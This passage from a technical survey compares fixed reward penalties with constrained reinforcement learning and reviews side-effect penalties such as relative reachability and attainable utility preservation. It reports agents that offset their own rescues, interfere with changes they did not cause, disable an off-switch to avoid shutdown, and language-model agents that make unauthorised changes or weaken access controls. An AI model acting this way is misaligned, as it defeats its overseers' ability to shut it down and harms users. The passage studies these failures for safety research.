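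## Whether a fixed penalty can replace a constraint

Suppose the robot may cross the flowers on at most one delivery in five. The designer might hope to avoid the constrained algorithms by finding the right penalty, but no fixed penalty reliably produces this behaviour. If the robot crosses on a fraction q of its deliveries and otherwise takes the detour, a penalty of w per crossing gives it an average return of

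4 + 2q − wq = 4 + (2 − w)q

This is a straight line in q, so the best q is at one end of the line unless the line is flat.

| Penalty weight w | Best crossing rate | Average task reward |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Below 2 | 1 | 6 |
| Exactly 2 | any rate from 0 to 1 | anything from 4 to 6 |
| Above 2 | 0 | 4 |

The optimal policy under the constraint crosses on 20% of deliveries and has a return of 4.4. With a fixed penalty, this policy is optimal only when w is exactly 2, and then every other mixture of crossings and detours is equally good.

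Subtracting 5q² from the average return would work, since the best q is then exactly 0.2. But that penalty depends on the robot's average behaviour over many deliveries, and no reward for individual steps can add up to it, because expected return is always linear in how often the agent takes each action.

Agents that deliberately act at random are a partial exception. Suppose the robot picks each option with probability proportional to exp(return / temperature), as in the earlier example. At temperature 1, a penalty of about 3.37 makes it cross on 20% of deliveries. It also quits on about 1%, so its average task reward is 4.34, close to the optimum. However, this penalty works only for one temperature and one set of routes.

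### Two published examples

Szepesvári gives a similar example in the blog post *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis*. There are two states, L and R, and two rewards, a main one and a second one that must average at least 0. In L, the agent can stay and earn nothing, or move to R, which gives 1 under the main reward and −1 under the second. In R, it can only stay, which gives 1 under both. The discount factor is 0, so only the first action counts.

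Suppose 75% of episodes start in L. An agent that always moves averages 1 on the main reward but −0.5 on the second, which breaks the limit. An agent that always stays averages 0.25 on both. The best permitted policy moves with probability 1/3, which gives 0.5 on the main reward and exactly 0 on the second. If the designer merges the rewards by adding λ times the second to the first, moving is worth 1 − λ and staying is worth 0. The agent then always moves if λ is below 1 and never moves if λ is above 1. If λ equals 1, moving and staying are worth the same.

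The example also shows that, under a limit, the best policy can depend on how often episodes start in each state. If only 60% of episodes start in L, the best policy there moves with probability 2/3, because the episodes that start in R leave more room under the limit. In an ordinary Markov decision process, some policy is best from every starting state, however often each one occurs.

*State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues, 2021) describes a practical task in which an agent must spend at least a third of its time in each of two regions, R₁ and R₂, and as much of the rest as possible at a base, R₀. From the base it must go to one of the regions, and from a region it can either stay or return to the base. Choosing between the available moves with equal probability solves the problem, because the agent spends a third of its time in each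 place.

Now replace the two limits with rewards of λ₁ and λ₂ for time in the regions, alongside a reward of 1 for time at the base:

- If both weights are below 1, the agent returns to the base whenever it can and spends half its time there.
- If the larger weight is above 1, the agent goes to that region and never leaves.
- If both weights are 1, every place is worth the same, so every policy is optimal.

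No weights single out a policy that meets both requirements. An agent can also spend a third of its time in each place without acting randomly if it repeats the cycle R₀, R₁, R₁, R₀, R₂, R₂, which only requires it to remember where it is in the cycle.

### Why the right weight does not give the right policy

These failures may seem to contradict a theorem about Lagrange multipliers. Write d(λ) for the highest value of the Lagrangian that any policy can reach at a given multiplier λ. For the flower bed, the Lagrangian is 4 + 2q − λ(q − 0.2), so

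d(λ) = 4 + 0.2λ + max(0, 2 − λ)

This gives 6 at λ = 0, 5.2 at λ = 1, 4.4 at λ = 2 and 4.6 at λ = 3. The lowest value, 4.4, equals the best return within the limit. The difference between the two is called the duality gap, and Calvo-Fullana and colleagues cite a proof that it is zero for constrained reinforcement learning problems in general.

A zero gap means that the right multiplier gives the best achievable return, but not necessarily a policy that achieves it within the limit. At λ = 2 the Lagrangian is 4.4 for every q, including q = 1, which breaks the limit on four deliveries out of five. Calvo-Fullana and colleagues can prove only that the constrained optimum is among the policies that are best at the right multiplier. In the monitoring problem, every policy is best at that multiplier, so finding the right one is as hard as solving the original problem.

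Such ties are common. Once the weights are fixed, the problem is an ordinary Markov decision process, which always has a non-random optimal policy. If every solution of the constrained problem is random, at least two policies must therefore tie for best at the right multiplier. Szepesvári compares this to rock-paper-scissors. Every strategy has the same expected winnings against an opponent who plays each move a third of the time, but only the equal mixture is safe, because the opponent could adapt to any other.

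A fixed penalty weight works when it makes a single policy optimal and that policy meets the limit without giving up more reward than necessary. The clearest case is a limit of zero crossings, which any weight above 2 enforces, just as a large enough penalty can rule out failure states.

Adjusting the penalty weight, or multiplier, during training doesn't automatically solve the problem either. Szepesvári simulated a choice between two actions, updating the policy and the multiplier at different speeds, and found that only the slower one settled at its optimal value. Most published algorithms that use two speeds update the multiplier more slowly, which in the simulation left the policy swinging between extremes. Szepesvári suggests updating the policy more slowly instead, but had not seen a complete proof that this works.

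Tessler and colleagues also change the multiplier slowest, yet they prove convergence. Their proof treats the policy as settling at one point for each value of the multiplier. In the flower-bed example, that point jumps at λ = 2 from always crossing to never crossing, so the proof probably does not apply there.

### Designers who do not want a random policy

Szepesvári notes that random decisions raise questions of accountability in products such as websites and self-driving cars. A company may not want to explain that its robot sometimes tramples flowers because it picks its route at random. If we allow only fixed routes, a penalty can fail in another way.

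Suppose the robot can also cut across a corner of the bed. This takes 5 steps and does 60% of the damage of a full crossing. The designer allows at most that much damage per delivery, so the best permitted route cuts the corner and returns 5. With a penalty of w for a full crossing, the three routes return

- 6 − w for crossing,
- 5 − 0.6w for cutting the corner, and
- 4 for the detour.

Cutting the corner beats crossing only if w is above 2.5 and beats the detour only if w is below about 1.67, so no weight makes it the best route or ties it for best.

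Ramirez and colleagues give a mathematical example of the same failure. The task is to minimise cos x for x between 0 and π/2, subject to sin x ≤ ε. For ε = 0.5, the answer is x = π/6, where cos x is about 0.87. With a fixed penalty, the function to minimise becomes

cos x + c sin x

This curve bulges upwards, so its lowest point is always at an end. If c is below 1, the minimum is at π/2, where sin x is 1 and exceeds the limit. If c is above 1, the minimum is at 0, which satisfies the limit but gives the worst possible value of cos x. At c = 1 both ends are equally low, and π/6 is still not a minimum. A Lagrangian method found the right answer at every limit tested, but only after its multiplier updates were damped.

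A weighted sum can find only trade-offs on the outer edge of the convex hull of the options. Cutting the corner lies inside that edge because a robot that crosses on 60% of its deliveries does the same average damage and earns a higher return, 5.2. Allowing random mixtures fills such gaps, which is why the duality gap was zero in the previous examples. A neural network that cannot represent the right mixture may face the harder version of the problem, in which the gaps remain.

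Constraints are also harder to use without randomness, because it is NP-hard to decide whether any non-random policy meets a set of limits. Szepesvári explains a proof that uses N towns joined by one-way roads, where the agent receives a reward of 1 each time it leaves its home town. A non-random policy always takes the same road out of a town, so the agent either never comes home or comes home every m steps and earns a return of 1/(1 − γ^m). A lower and an upper limit can together require the return to equal 1/(1 − γ^N). To meet them, the agent must visit every town exactly once before coming home, and deciding whether such a tour exists is NP-complete.

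### What a single reward can express

These examples bear on the reward hypothesis, Richard Sutton's proposal that every goal can be thought of as maximising the expected sum of a single reward. Szepesvári concludes that the hypothesis appears too limiting for problems with constraints on expected totals.

Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2023) showed in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* that a designer's preferences are equivalent to maximising a per-step reward exactly when they satisfy five axioms. Four are the standard axioms of expected utility theory, and the fifth concerns how preferences carry over from one time step to the next.

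A limit on the crossing rate violates independence, one of the standard axioms. Independence requires that a preference between two options survive when both are mixed with the same third option in the same proportions. The designer prefers always taking the detour to always crossing, because always crossing breaks the limit. Suppose the designer mixes each option with the detour, using the original option on 10% of deliveries and the detour on the other 90%. The detour mixed with itself still returns 4. The other mixture crosses on 10% of deliveries, which is within the limit, and returns 4.2, so the designer now prefers the option that includes crossing.

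Skalse and Abate (2023) reach a related result in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards to Express Multi-Objective, Risk-Sensitive, and Modal Tasks*. They show that a rule for ranking policies by several rewards must essentially be a fixed weighted sum of those rewards if a single reward that depends only on the current step is to give the same ranking. Such a reward also cannot express most attitudes to risk, or most "modal" goals, which concern what the agent could do as well as what it does, such as a requirement that a robot always be able to return to its starting point.

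Both results are about ranking all policies, but a designer usually needs only the right optimum. A reward could rank bad policies wrongly and still have that optimum. The results also depend on what the state includes, so an agent that remembers its past costs can satisfy some goals that the original reward could not express.

### Fixed and adaptive weights in experiments

In practice, designers also have to find a reasonable weight with a limited number of training runs. Achiam and colleagues compared CPO with fixed weights of 1, 5 and 50. When a four-legged robot had to run in a circle without leaving a safe zone, a weight of 1 led it to pursue reward while incurring enormous constraint costs. With a weight of 5, it kept those costs low but never learned to earn any reward. This resembles the jump at w = 2 in the flower-bed example, although the robot may instead have failed to learn under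 the larger penalty. Some weight between 1 and 5 might have worked.

Tessler and colleagues tested fixed weights of 0, 0.00001, 0.1 and 100 with a 25% torque limit. The table compares their adaptive method with the fixed weight that earned the most reward within the limit.

| Robot | Best fixed weight within the limit | Reward (torque) | Reward with adaptive weight (torque) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
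| Swimmer | 100 | 12 (2.4%) | 73 (24.0%) |
| Walker | 0 | 3,364 (24.6%) | 592 (25.2%) |
| Hopper | 0.1 | 866 (15.7%) | 1,139 (26.0%) |
| Humanoid | none | – | 606 (24.3%) |
| Half-cheetah | 0.1 | −0.4 (13.9%) | 1,547 (26.7%) |
| Ant | 0.1 | 1,012 (16.6%) | 1,032 (15.2%) |

The adaptive weight was clearly better for the swimmer and the humanoid. For the hopper and the half-cheetah, it earned more reward but slightly exceeded the limit. It made almost no difference for the ant, and the walker did not need a penalty.

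The results also show that a weight transfers poorly between tasks. With a weight of 0.1, the ant kept 77% of its unpenalised reward and the half-cheetah kept none. Tessler and colleagues suggest that a large fixed penalty can dominate early in training, when the agent earns little reward, and trap it in a poor policy. But they tested no weights between 0.00001 and 0.1, a gap of four orders of magnitude, so their results provide little evidence of how well a carefully tuned weight would do.

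Tuning a fixed penalty also takes extra training. Ramirez and colleagues describe a neural network that had to have at least half of its parameters set to zero. Finding a suitable fixed weight took seven complete training runs, whereas a constrained method can do it in one. In their timing tests, adjusting the weight during training added only about 5% to the running time for one task and under 2% for another.

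In the paper's classification task, the predicted probability of one class had to average at least 70%. The adaptive method reached 84% accuracy at that limit, while the closest fixed weight overshot the limit and reached only 74% accuracy. The paper acknowledges that a finer search might have found a fixed weight that met the limit exactly.

The 2026 tutoring study *MC-CPO* reports the most one-sided result against fixed penalties. In a simulated course with 25 concepts, agents trained with five penalty weights from 0.05 to 5 had the same average return, 34.79, as agents trained without a penalty, and they never stayed within the limits on learning-related costs. The study's constrained method stayed within all the limits in 8 of 10 runs.

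However, this is weak evidence about penalties. The constrained method also blocks any concept whose prerequisites the student has not mastered, so the adaptive weights were not the only difference. The paper is also inconsistent about the penalty. It defines the penalty as a deduction for costs, but attributes the failure with 25 concepts to a term based on the student's progress. That term was nearly zero at each step, so multiplying it by 5 would not change much.

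The study's simplest test suggests that a fixed penalty can work. The agent chooses between an action with a reward of 1 and a cost of 1, and an action with a reward of 0.6 and no cost. The cost limit is zero, so the agent should choose the second action, and any penalty above 0.4 makes that choice optimal.

### When a price is the better model

So far, a policy has counted as successful only if it met the limit. But if every trampled bed does the same harm, the designer should set a fixed penalty equal to that harm, and a limit gives the wrong behaviour. Suppose each crossing does as much harm as 3 extra steps. The table compares a penalty of 3 with a limit of one crossing in five, using the task reward minus this harm.

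| Situation | Average score with a penalty of 3 | Average score with the limit |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Detour of 6 steps | 4.0 | 3.8 |
| Detour of 9 steps | 3.0 | 1.4 |
| Detour blocked | 3.0 | 0.6 |

When the detour is short, the limit lets the robot trample flowers to save 2 steps, although the harm is as bad as 3 extra steps. When the detour is long or blocked, the limit forbids crossings that would do more good than harm. The multiplier differs between the three situations, so the same limit implies three different values for the flowers.

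Ramirez and colleagues favour penalties for soft preferences. They also exempt classical penalty methods from their criticism, because these methods penalise a solution only for the amount by which it exceeds its limit.

A limit makes more sense than a fixed penalty when the harm from one violation depends on the others. A flower bed might recover from one crossing a week but not from five. The penalty for the fifth crossing should then be larger than for the first, so a fixed penalty per crossing is wrong. The robot can take this into account only if it knows how often it has already crossed.

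### Putting the budget into the state

Calvo-Fullana and colleagues give the agent this knowledge by making the multiplier λ part of the state. During training, the agent learns the best policy for every value of λ, which is an ordinary reinforcement learning problem. After training, the program keeps updating λ as the agent acts, and the agent switches policies to match.

As long as the flower-bed robot's λ stays above zero, λ is proportional to the number of crossings so far minus the number allowed. When the robot is over its allowance, λ is high and the robot takes the detour.

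The guarantee is about the whole sequence of actions, not about any single policy. If some policy satisfies the limits with room to spare, and the measured averages are unbiased, then the long-run costs respect the limits with probability 1. The average reward falls short of the optimum by at most

ηB²/2

where η is the multiplier's step size and B is the largest possible difference between a single cost and its limit. With η = 0.6 and B = 0.8, the robot would average at least 4.2, compared with the optimum of 4.4.

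In a larger version of the monitoring task, an agent had to spend at least 20%, 15%, 10% and 5% of its time in four regions. The method met all four requirements in each of 100 runs of 200,000 steps. Standard methods that adjust the policy and λ together can also meet such limits on average, but only if they keep learning during use. In the three-state task, such a method took thousands of rounds to change its behaviour after λ had passed the switching point, so its temporary violations were larger.

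Jiang, Mai and colleagues (2023), in *Solving Richly Constrained Reinforcement Learning through State Augmentation and Reward Penalties*, instead add the cost accumulated so far to the state. Write G for the return of a run, D for its total cost and b for the budget. With a penalty weight w, the return becomes

G if D ≤ b

G − wD if D > b

Suppose a run is a week of five deliveries with a budget of one crossing. A week with one crossing returns 6 + 4 × 4 = 22. A week with five crossings returns 30 − 5w, which is less than 22 when w is above 1.6. Weeks with two, three or four crossings then also return less than 22, so the best robot crosses once a week and averages 4.4 per delivery. It reaches the constrained optimum with a fixed penalty and no randomness because it can remember whether it has already crossed.

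Jiang and colleagues prove bounds on the weight for several kinds of limit. Let V be the best return without a limit and V_b the best return if every run must stay within the budget. To keep the probability of exceeding the budget at or below α, it is enough that

w ≥ (V − V_b) / (αb)

For the weekly robot, V is 30 and V_b is 22, so α = 0.1 gives a weight of 80. This weight is safe but far above the 1.6 that the robot needs.

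To keep the expected cost within the budget, it is enough that

w ≥ (V − V_b) / φ

Here φ is the budget minus the highest expected cost that any policy can incur from runs that stay within the budget. A robot that crosses exactly once every week incurs a cost equal to the budget, so φ is 0 and no finite weight satisfies the bound. The theorem therefore gives no usable weight for this example, although a small one works. Even when the bound is finite, the theorem guarantees only that the policy meets the limit, so the policy may be more cautious than necessary.

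In practice, Jiang and colleagues lower the weight during training in their version of DQN rather than keeping it fixed. They multiply it by 0.95 whenever recent runs have all stayed within the budget, down to a minimum. They also divide each penalty by γ^t, where t is the time step, to cancel the discounting. With γ = 0.99, this multiplies a penalty by about 23,000 after 1,000 steps, which could make training unstable in long tasks.

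Another weakness is that the penalty jumps when a run's cost exceeds the budget. With b = 25 and w = 2, the penalty rises from 0 to 52 when the cost goes from 25 to 26. Neural networks tend to smooth over such jumps, so the agent's estimates may be least accurate near the budget limit, where it has to decide whether to stop.

Another version in the same paper penalizes only the excess, w(D − b), so the run with a cost of 26 loses 2. The weekly robot then needs a weight above 2 instead of 1.6. The resulting policy is optimal among those whose expected excess is at most some number β, which is no larger than (V − V_b)/w. But the designer chooses w, not β, and has to find the weight that gives a particular β by trial and error.

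## Penalties for side effects and the failures they produced

The penalties and limits discussed so far cover only what the designer anticipated. A robot that loses reward for crossing the flower bed may still knock over a pot or leave the gate open, because nobody penalized those actions. A side-effect penalty removes the need to list every unwanted change. The agent loses reward for any change to its surroundings that the task did not require.

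Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, split such a penalty into a baseline and a deviation measure. The baseline is a state s' to compare the present state s with, such as the garden as it would be if the robot had never moved. The deviation measure d gives the size of the difference. At each step the agent receives

r − w × d(s; s')

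where r is the task reward and w is the penalty weight. They preferred a penalty to a hard constraint because some tasks need irreversible changes. An agent that may never do anything irreversible cannot make an omelette. With a suitable weight, it will break eggs for the large reward of an omelette but will not break a vase to save a few steps.

### Measuring how much has changed

The simplest deviation measure is how hard it would be to get back to the baseline state. Krakovna and colleagues define the reachability of state y from state x as

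R(x; y) = the highest expected value of γ^N

where N is the number of steps from x to y. The deviation is then 1 − R(s; s'). But this gives the maximum of 1 after any irreversible action, whether the agent breaks one vase or a hundred.

A penalty for actions that cannot be exactly undone failed in a small grid world where the agent had to push a box out of its way. Pushing the box down was quicker but wedged it permanently in a corner, while pushing it to the right left it movable. The agent could not exactly undo either push, because it ended up on the other side of the box, so both pushes received the same penalty and the agent chose the quicker one.

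Their alternative, relative reachability, counts the states that the agent can no longer reach:

d(s; s') = the average over all states x of max(R(s'; x) − R(s; x), 0)

Wedging the box makes every state with the box elsewhere unreachable, so it receives a larger penalty than pushing the box to the right. With this measure, the agent took the longer route.

In the flower-bed example, suppose that γ is 1, trampled flowers never recover, and nothing else the robot does is irreversible. Half of all states have intact flowers, and crossing the bed makes those states unreachable, so the deviation is 0.5. If the robot incurs the penalty for this deviation once, it takes the detour when w is above 4, and when the detour is blocked it still delivers the parcel as long as w is below 12. The penalty doesn't use a flower sensor, but the robot's description of the state must still distinguish intact flowers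 from trampled ones.

The measure grows with the damage, but more slowly than one might want. If a room holds many vases, each either intact or broken, then breaking k of them makes a fraction 1 − 1/2^k of the states unreachable. Breaking the first vase adds 0.5 to the measure, the second adds 0.25 and the tenth adds about 0.001. An agent that has already broken several vases therefore has little reason to spare the rest. Krakovna and colleagues suggest giving some states more weight than others, perhaps based on human feedback, which might help.

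### What to compare the present state with

The obvious baseline for a side-effect penalty is the agent's starting state. Krakovna and colleagues tested it in a restaurant environment where a conveyor belt carries a dish of sushi to a customer, who eats it. The agent earns a reward of 50 for reaching a goal, which it can reach just as quickly without touching the sushi. But once the customer has eaten, the agent can no longer reach any state with sushi in it, so it took the sushi off the belt to avoid the penalty. They call this interference, meaning that the agent prevents changes it did not cause. The review *Low impact agency* (2023) drops the starting-state baseline for this reason.

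An inaction baseline removes that incentive. It is the state the world would now be in if the agent had done nothing since the start. The customer would have eaten the sushi anyway, so the agent incurs no penalty for allowing it.

This baseline failed in another world, where the agent gets a reward of 50 for taking a vase off a belt before it falls and breaks. Without the agent the vase would have broken, so an intact vase counts as a deviation at every later step. Suppose the penalty for the deviation is 1 per step and 15 steps remain. Keeping the vase safe brings a total penalty of 15, while putting it back on the belt brings a penalty only for the few steps until it breaks. The agent collected the reward and put the vase back. This behaviour, called offsetting, is reward hacking caused by the penalty. One version of relative reachability, with γ set to 1 and only losses of reachability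 penalized, avoided offsetting. It gives no penalty for taking the vase off the belt, because the agent could still put it back.

*Conservative Agency* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019) introduced the stepwise inaction baseline, the state that would have resulted if the agent had done nothing on its latest step only. The penalty then counts each action once, when the agent takes it. After rescuing the vase, the agent can stand still without penalty, so it has no reason to put the vase back.

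A stepwise comparison misses delayed effects. When an agent drops a vase from a high window, the vase is still intact one step later. By the time it hits the ground, doing nothing would no longer save it, so the broken vase is part of the baseline. The fix is to simulate the future from both the state after the action and the state after doing nothing, with the agent inactive from then on, and compare the results. Turner and colleagues compare them at a single later step. Krakovna and colleagues average over all later steps, giving less weight to distant ones.

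*Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2020) gives an example in which even this repair fails. An agent has to leave a house to go to the shop. If it leaves the door open, the wind knocks over a vase. The simulation predicts this as soon as the agent opens the door, so the agent is penalized for the vase at that point. From then on, the vase will break if the agent does nothing, and the agent gains nothing by closing the door. If the deviation measure counts every change and not only losses, the agent is penalized for closing the door, because doing so alters what would have happened.

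The designer wants the agent to close the door but not to put the rescued vase back on the belt, although both actions are offsetting, meaning they undo something the agent did. *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* (2021) concludes that offsetting is unsolved, because the available baselines either allow all offsetting or remove every incentive for it.

Doing nothing can also be a poor baseline. In the 2018 paper, Krakovna and colleagues describe an agent driving along a winding road. If the agent did nothing, the car would crash, so spilling coffee in the car adds no damage relative to that baseline. Following the road would be a better baseline, but the designer would then need a new one for each task.

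### Preserving the ability to pursue other goals

Turner and colleagues replaced reachable states with achievable goals in a method called attainable utility preservation (AUP). The designer supplies several auxiliary reward functions, which can be random. Let Q_i(s, a) be the best return that the agent could get under auxiliary reward i after taking action a in state s, and let ∅ be the action of doing nothing. Then

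PENALTY(s, a) = Σ_i |Q_i(s, a) − Q_i(s, ∅)|

SCALE(s) = Σ_i Q_i(s, ∅)

and the agent receives

R(s, a) − w × PENALTY(s, a) / SCALE(s)

Suppose the robot could earn 10 under one auxiliary reward and 6 under another after doing nothing, and that stepping onto the flowers would cut the 6 to 2. The penalty for the step is then 4/16 of w. The hope is that damage which limits many arbitrary goals also limits the intended one, so avoiding that damage protects the intended goal even though nobody has written it down. In the box world, five random reward functions were enough to prevent the side effect.

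The penalty counts both gains and losses in the agent's ability to earn auxiliary rewards, to discourage the agent from avoiding shutdown. If an operator is about to switch the agent off, disabling the switch lets the agent earn more under almost every auxiliary reward. A penalty on losses alone would not discourage this. However, the agent also loses reward for making improvements, so a robot might be reluctant to water the flowers on its way.

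Turner and colleagues compared versions of AUP in five grid worlds. In two of them, an agent with no penalty wedged a crate in a corner and bumped into a person, while every version of AUP avoided both. The versions differed in the other three worlds.

| Version | Leaves the off-switch alone | Leaves the rescued vase alone | Lets a moving pallet pass |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AUP with simulated futures | yes | yes | yes |
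| AUP without simulated futures | no | yes | yes |
| Starting-state baseline | no | yes | no |
| Inaction baseline | yes | no | yes |
| Penalty on losses only | no | yes | yes |
| No penalty | no | yes | yes |

The agent with no penalty passes the last two tests, so a badly chosen penalty can cause harmful behaviour that the task reward alone would not.

AUP without simulated futures fails on the off-switch because it compares disabling the switch now with being able to disable it one step later. With an auxiliary reward of 1 for every step that the agent stays on and a discount factor of 0.996, disabling the switch now is worth 1/(1 − 0.996) = 250. Doing nothing now is worth 249, only 1 less, because Q_i is calculated as if the agent will pursue the auxiliary reward from the next step on, and it could still disable the switch then. If the agent instead compares staying on with actually being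 off, the difference is about 250. The version that passed every test simulated nine steps ahead with a perfect model of its world, which an agent outside a grid world would not have.

### Counting future tasks

The three baselines came from trial and error in toy worlds. In the 2020 paper, Krakovna and colleagues tried to derive the penalty from an account of why side effects matter. A broken vase is bad, they argue, because somebody may later want the agent to put flowers in it. They therefore reward the agent for being able to complete a second, unknown task after the present one:

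r_aux(s) = w × D(s) × Σ_i F(i) V_i(s)

Each future task i is to reach a goal state. F(i) is the probability of task i, and V_i(s) is the expected value of γ^N, where N is the number of steps needed to reach that goal from s. D is 1 in a final state and 1 − γ elsewhere.

This reward resembles a potential, and the difference between the two shows why it can work. Write A(s) for the sum Σ_i F(i) V_i(s). Over an episode, the discounted extra rewards add up to

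w × [A(s₀) + γ(A(s₁) − A(s₀)) + γ²(A(s₂) − A(s₁)) + …]

Apart from the constant A(s₀), the agent's reward at each step is the change in A. HPRS uses the same form of reward. Because this reward does not cancel as a proper potential would, sparing the vase can become the best policy.

The basic version still causes interference, since the agent keeps more future tasks open by taking the customer's sushi. Krakovna and colleagues gave this a formal definition. An added reward creates an incentive to interfere if, with the task reward removed, some policy earns more than the baseline policy, such as doing nothing. Their remedy is to imagine a second agent that has followed the baseline policy from the start and now sits in state s'. The real agent gets credit for a future task only once both would have completed it:

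V_i(s, s') = E[γ^max(N_i(s), N_i(s'))]

The larger of the two numbers is never below N_i(s'), so the agent cannot earn more than it would by following the baseline policy. The proof requires a deterministic world. If a visitor knocks over a vase 10% of the time, the visitor must do the same thing for both agents, which is hard to arrange outside a simulation.

The table gives the average number of interferences or side effects per episode. The last column is for a task in which the agent collects coins and can push two boxes into positions it cannot retrieve them from.

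| Added reward | Sushi | Vase in the way | Box | Coins and two boxes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Ability to return to the start | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Future tasks, no baseline | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Future tasks with baseline | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| The same, estimated by a neural network | 0.05 | 0.12 | 0.22 | 0.53 |

The exact method ran out of memory with three boxes. The network could handle them, but its agent still caused about one side effect per episode, compared with three without the added reward.

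Because the imagined agent does nothing from the start, the real agent again has an incentive to offset the effects of its own actions. The 2020 paper accepts this incentive because it also makes the agent close the door, and relies on the task reward to prevent harmful offsetting. If the designer rewards the agent for every step on which the vase is intact, instead of once for the rescue, the agent loses reward by putting the vase back on the belt. This seems reasonable, but the designer still has to describe the task with some care.

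### Results in SafeLife

*SafeLife 1.0* (2019) introduced a harder test, built on Conway's Game of Life, in which cells on a grid live or die depending on how many living neighbours they have. The agent moves through large, randomly generated levels. Its task might be to create patterns of grey cells or remove red ones. Green patterns stand for things it should leave alone. The first agents trained on these levels performed their tasks well but caused large side effects.

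*Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli, 2020) adapted AUP to these levels, which have billions of possible states. The agent first moved at random for 100,000 steps, and a neural network learned to compress the agent's observations into a single number, which served as the only auxiliary reward. The agent learned the Q-function for that reward over another million steps, then trained on the task reward minus the penalty. The side-effect score compares the green cells at the end with where they would have been without the agent, and disturbing one pattern adds about 4.

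The table compares AUP with PPO, the same learning algorithm trained on the task reward alone.

| Task | Reward with AUP | Side effects with AUP, as a share of PPO's |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Create grey cells | higher than PPO | 28% |
| Remove red cells | about the same | about 75% |
| Create grey cells among more green patterns | lower than PPO | 63% |
| Create grey cells while new yellow cells appear at random | 111% of PPO's | 39% |

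Turner and colleagues also tested a simple penalty for every cell that differed from the start of the level. On the three tasks where little changes by itself, the penalty prevented side effects as well as AUP or better, though agents trained with it earned less reward. On the task where cells appear at random, the agent wandered and usually earned nothing, much as the starting-state baseline failed in the far smaller sushi restaurant environment.

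The gain in reward on two tasks was surprising, because a penalty should not improve task performance. Turner and colleagues suggested that the penalty may have acted as a shaping reward, but did not test this. They also could not explain why one auxiliary reward worked well and four or eight worked worse, even though using more had helped in the small grid worlds.

The size of the benefit is uncertain. In a separate set of runs on the first task, AUP with the same settings caused just over half the side effects that PPO did, rather than 28%, and results depended on which levels the agents got. Turner and colleagues also tested the agents on the levels they had trained on, usually eight. Side effects tended to increase with more levels, although AUP still did better than PPO.

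### Side effects in recent agents

*An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (2026) points out that AUP and the future-task reward protect what the agent itself could do later. Other people's interests count only if they coincide with the agent's options. In *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism*, Tong, Lu and colleagues (2025) show how far those interests and options can diverge. Their agent earns 1 for reaching a goal and loses 0.01 per step, and it can smash large vats that stand in its way, some of which have a person trapped inside.

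Tong and colleagues used a penalty similar to AUP's, but counted only losses in the agent's ability to achieve auxiliary goals. When an empty vat stood on the shortest path, the penalty raised the share of vats left intact from 4% to over 99%. But when the vat held a person, the penalty cut the rescue rate from 98.7% of episodes to 0.3%. Agents without the penalty had freed the person simply by breaking through the vat on the shortest path. The researchers then added a reward for improving the trapped person's situation, which the agent estimates by applying its own auxiliary Q-functions to that person's position. The rescue rate rose to 99.8%, and the agent still spared empty vats. This worked in a simple grid where being trapped is bad for everyone.

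*Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026) reports that researchers have mostly measured the side effects of language-model agents without training the agents to avoid them. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) gave 11 models 201 office tasks involving email, calendars and support tickets. A program compared every change a model made with the changes the user had authorised. This avoids having to choose a baseline, but someone has to list the permitted changes for each task.

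The models achieved the user's goal in 89.2% of runs and made an unauthorised change in 15.2%. Among the runs that achieved the goal, 12.8% included such a change, but this figure is a little misleading because it includes ambiguous requests, where the model should have asked a question and the benchmark automatically counts the goal as met. On clear requests, the share was 4.1%. Across all tasks, the rate of unauthorised changes ranged from 5.5% for Gemini 3.1 Pro to 25.9% for Qwen 3.5 Plus, though newer models have since replaced several of those tested. *VeriHarm-Bench* (2026) studies the same problem, which it calls "harmful success", in coding agents, which may delete unrelated files or weaken access controls while completing a harmless request.

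### What still depends on the weight

With a side-effect penalty, the designer doesn't have to list every forbidden change but still has to choose the penalty's weight, w. In their 2018 experiments, Krakovna and colleagues tried eight weights from 0.1 to 300 in each world and kept the one that scored best on a hidden performance measure that included side effects. This is a fair way to compare baselines, but a designer who had such a measure could use it as the reward and would not need the penalty.

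In the small grid worlds, an AUP agent never goes to the goal if the penalty weight w is above 1. Reaching the goal ends the episode, so every Q_i drops to 0, PENALTY equals SCALE, and the agent receives 1 − w, which is then negative. If w is too small, the side effects return. Turner and colleagues propose starting with a high weight and lowering it until the agent does something useful. The 2020 future-task experiments similarly used the highest weight at which the agent still earned full reward on its task, or at least 90% of it when a network made the estimates.

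This procedure has the advantage that nobody needs to measure side effects, but it sets the penalty for a side effect as high as the task permits, regardless of how bad the designer thinks the harm is. If the detour around the flowers is blocked, it sets a penalty of almost 6 for crossing them. If the designer values the bed at 3 steps, the robot would then take a 9-step detour that it should have skipped.

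The range of workable weights can also be narrow. In SafeLife, AUP worked with a final weight of 0.1, but the agent became more cautious at 0.5 and stopped moving entirely at higher values, much like the agents in Li and Shi's inaction trap. These weights are not comparable with the earlier ones because the SafeLife version leaves out SCALE. Turner and colleagues raised the weight gradually from 0.001 so that the agent could learn the task first. Tong and colleagues found little difference between most weights from 1 to 20, but at 1 the agent could smash empty vats to save time.

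Some researchers replace the weight with a quantity that is easier to judge. *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* describes earlier work by Saisubramanian and colleagues in which the designer sets a slack, the amount of task performance the agent may give up to reduce side effects. With a slack of 2, the robot takes the 6-step detour around the flower bed. If the detour is blocked, it crosses the bed, because quitting would reduce task performance by 6. Saisubramanian and colleagues learn the penalty from human feedback, and *Adaptive Querying for Reward Learning from Human Feedback* (2024) presents another method for doing so.

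Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, note that AUP offers no principled way to choose the weight, and adjust it while the agent is in use:

new w = w + η × (loss − α)

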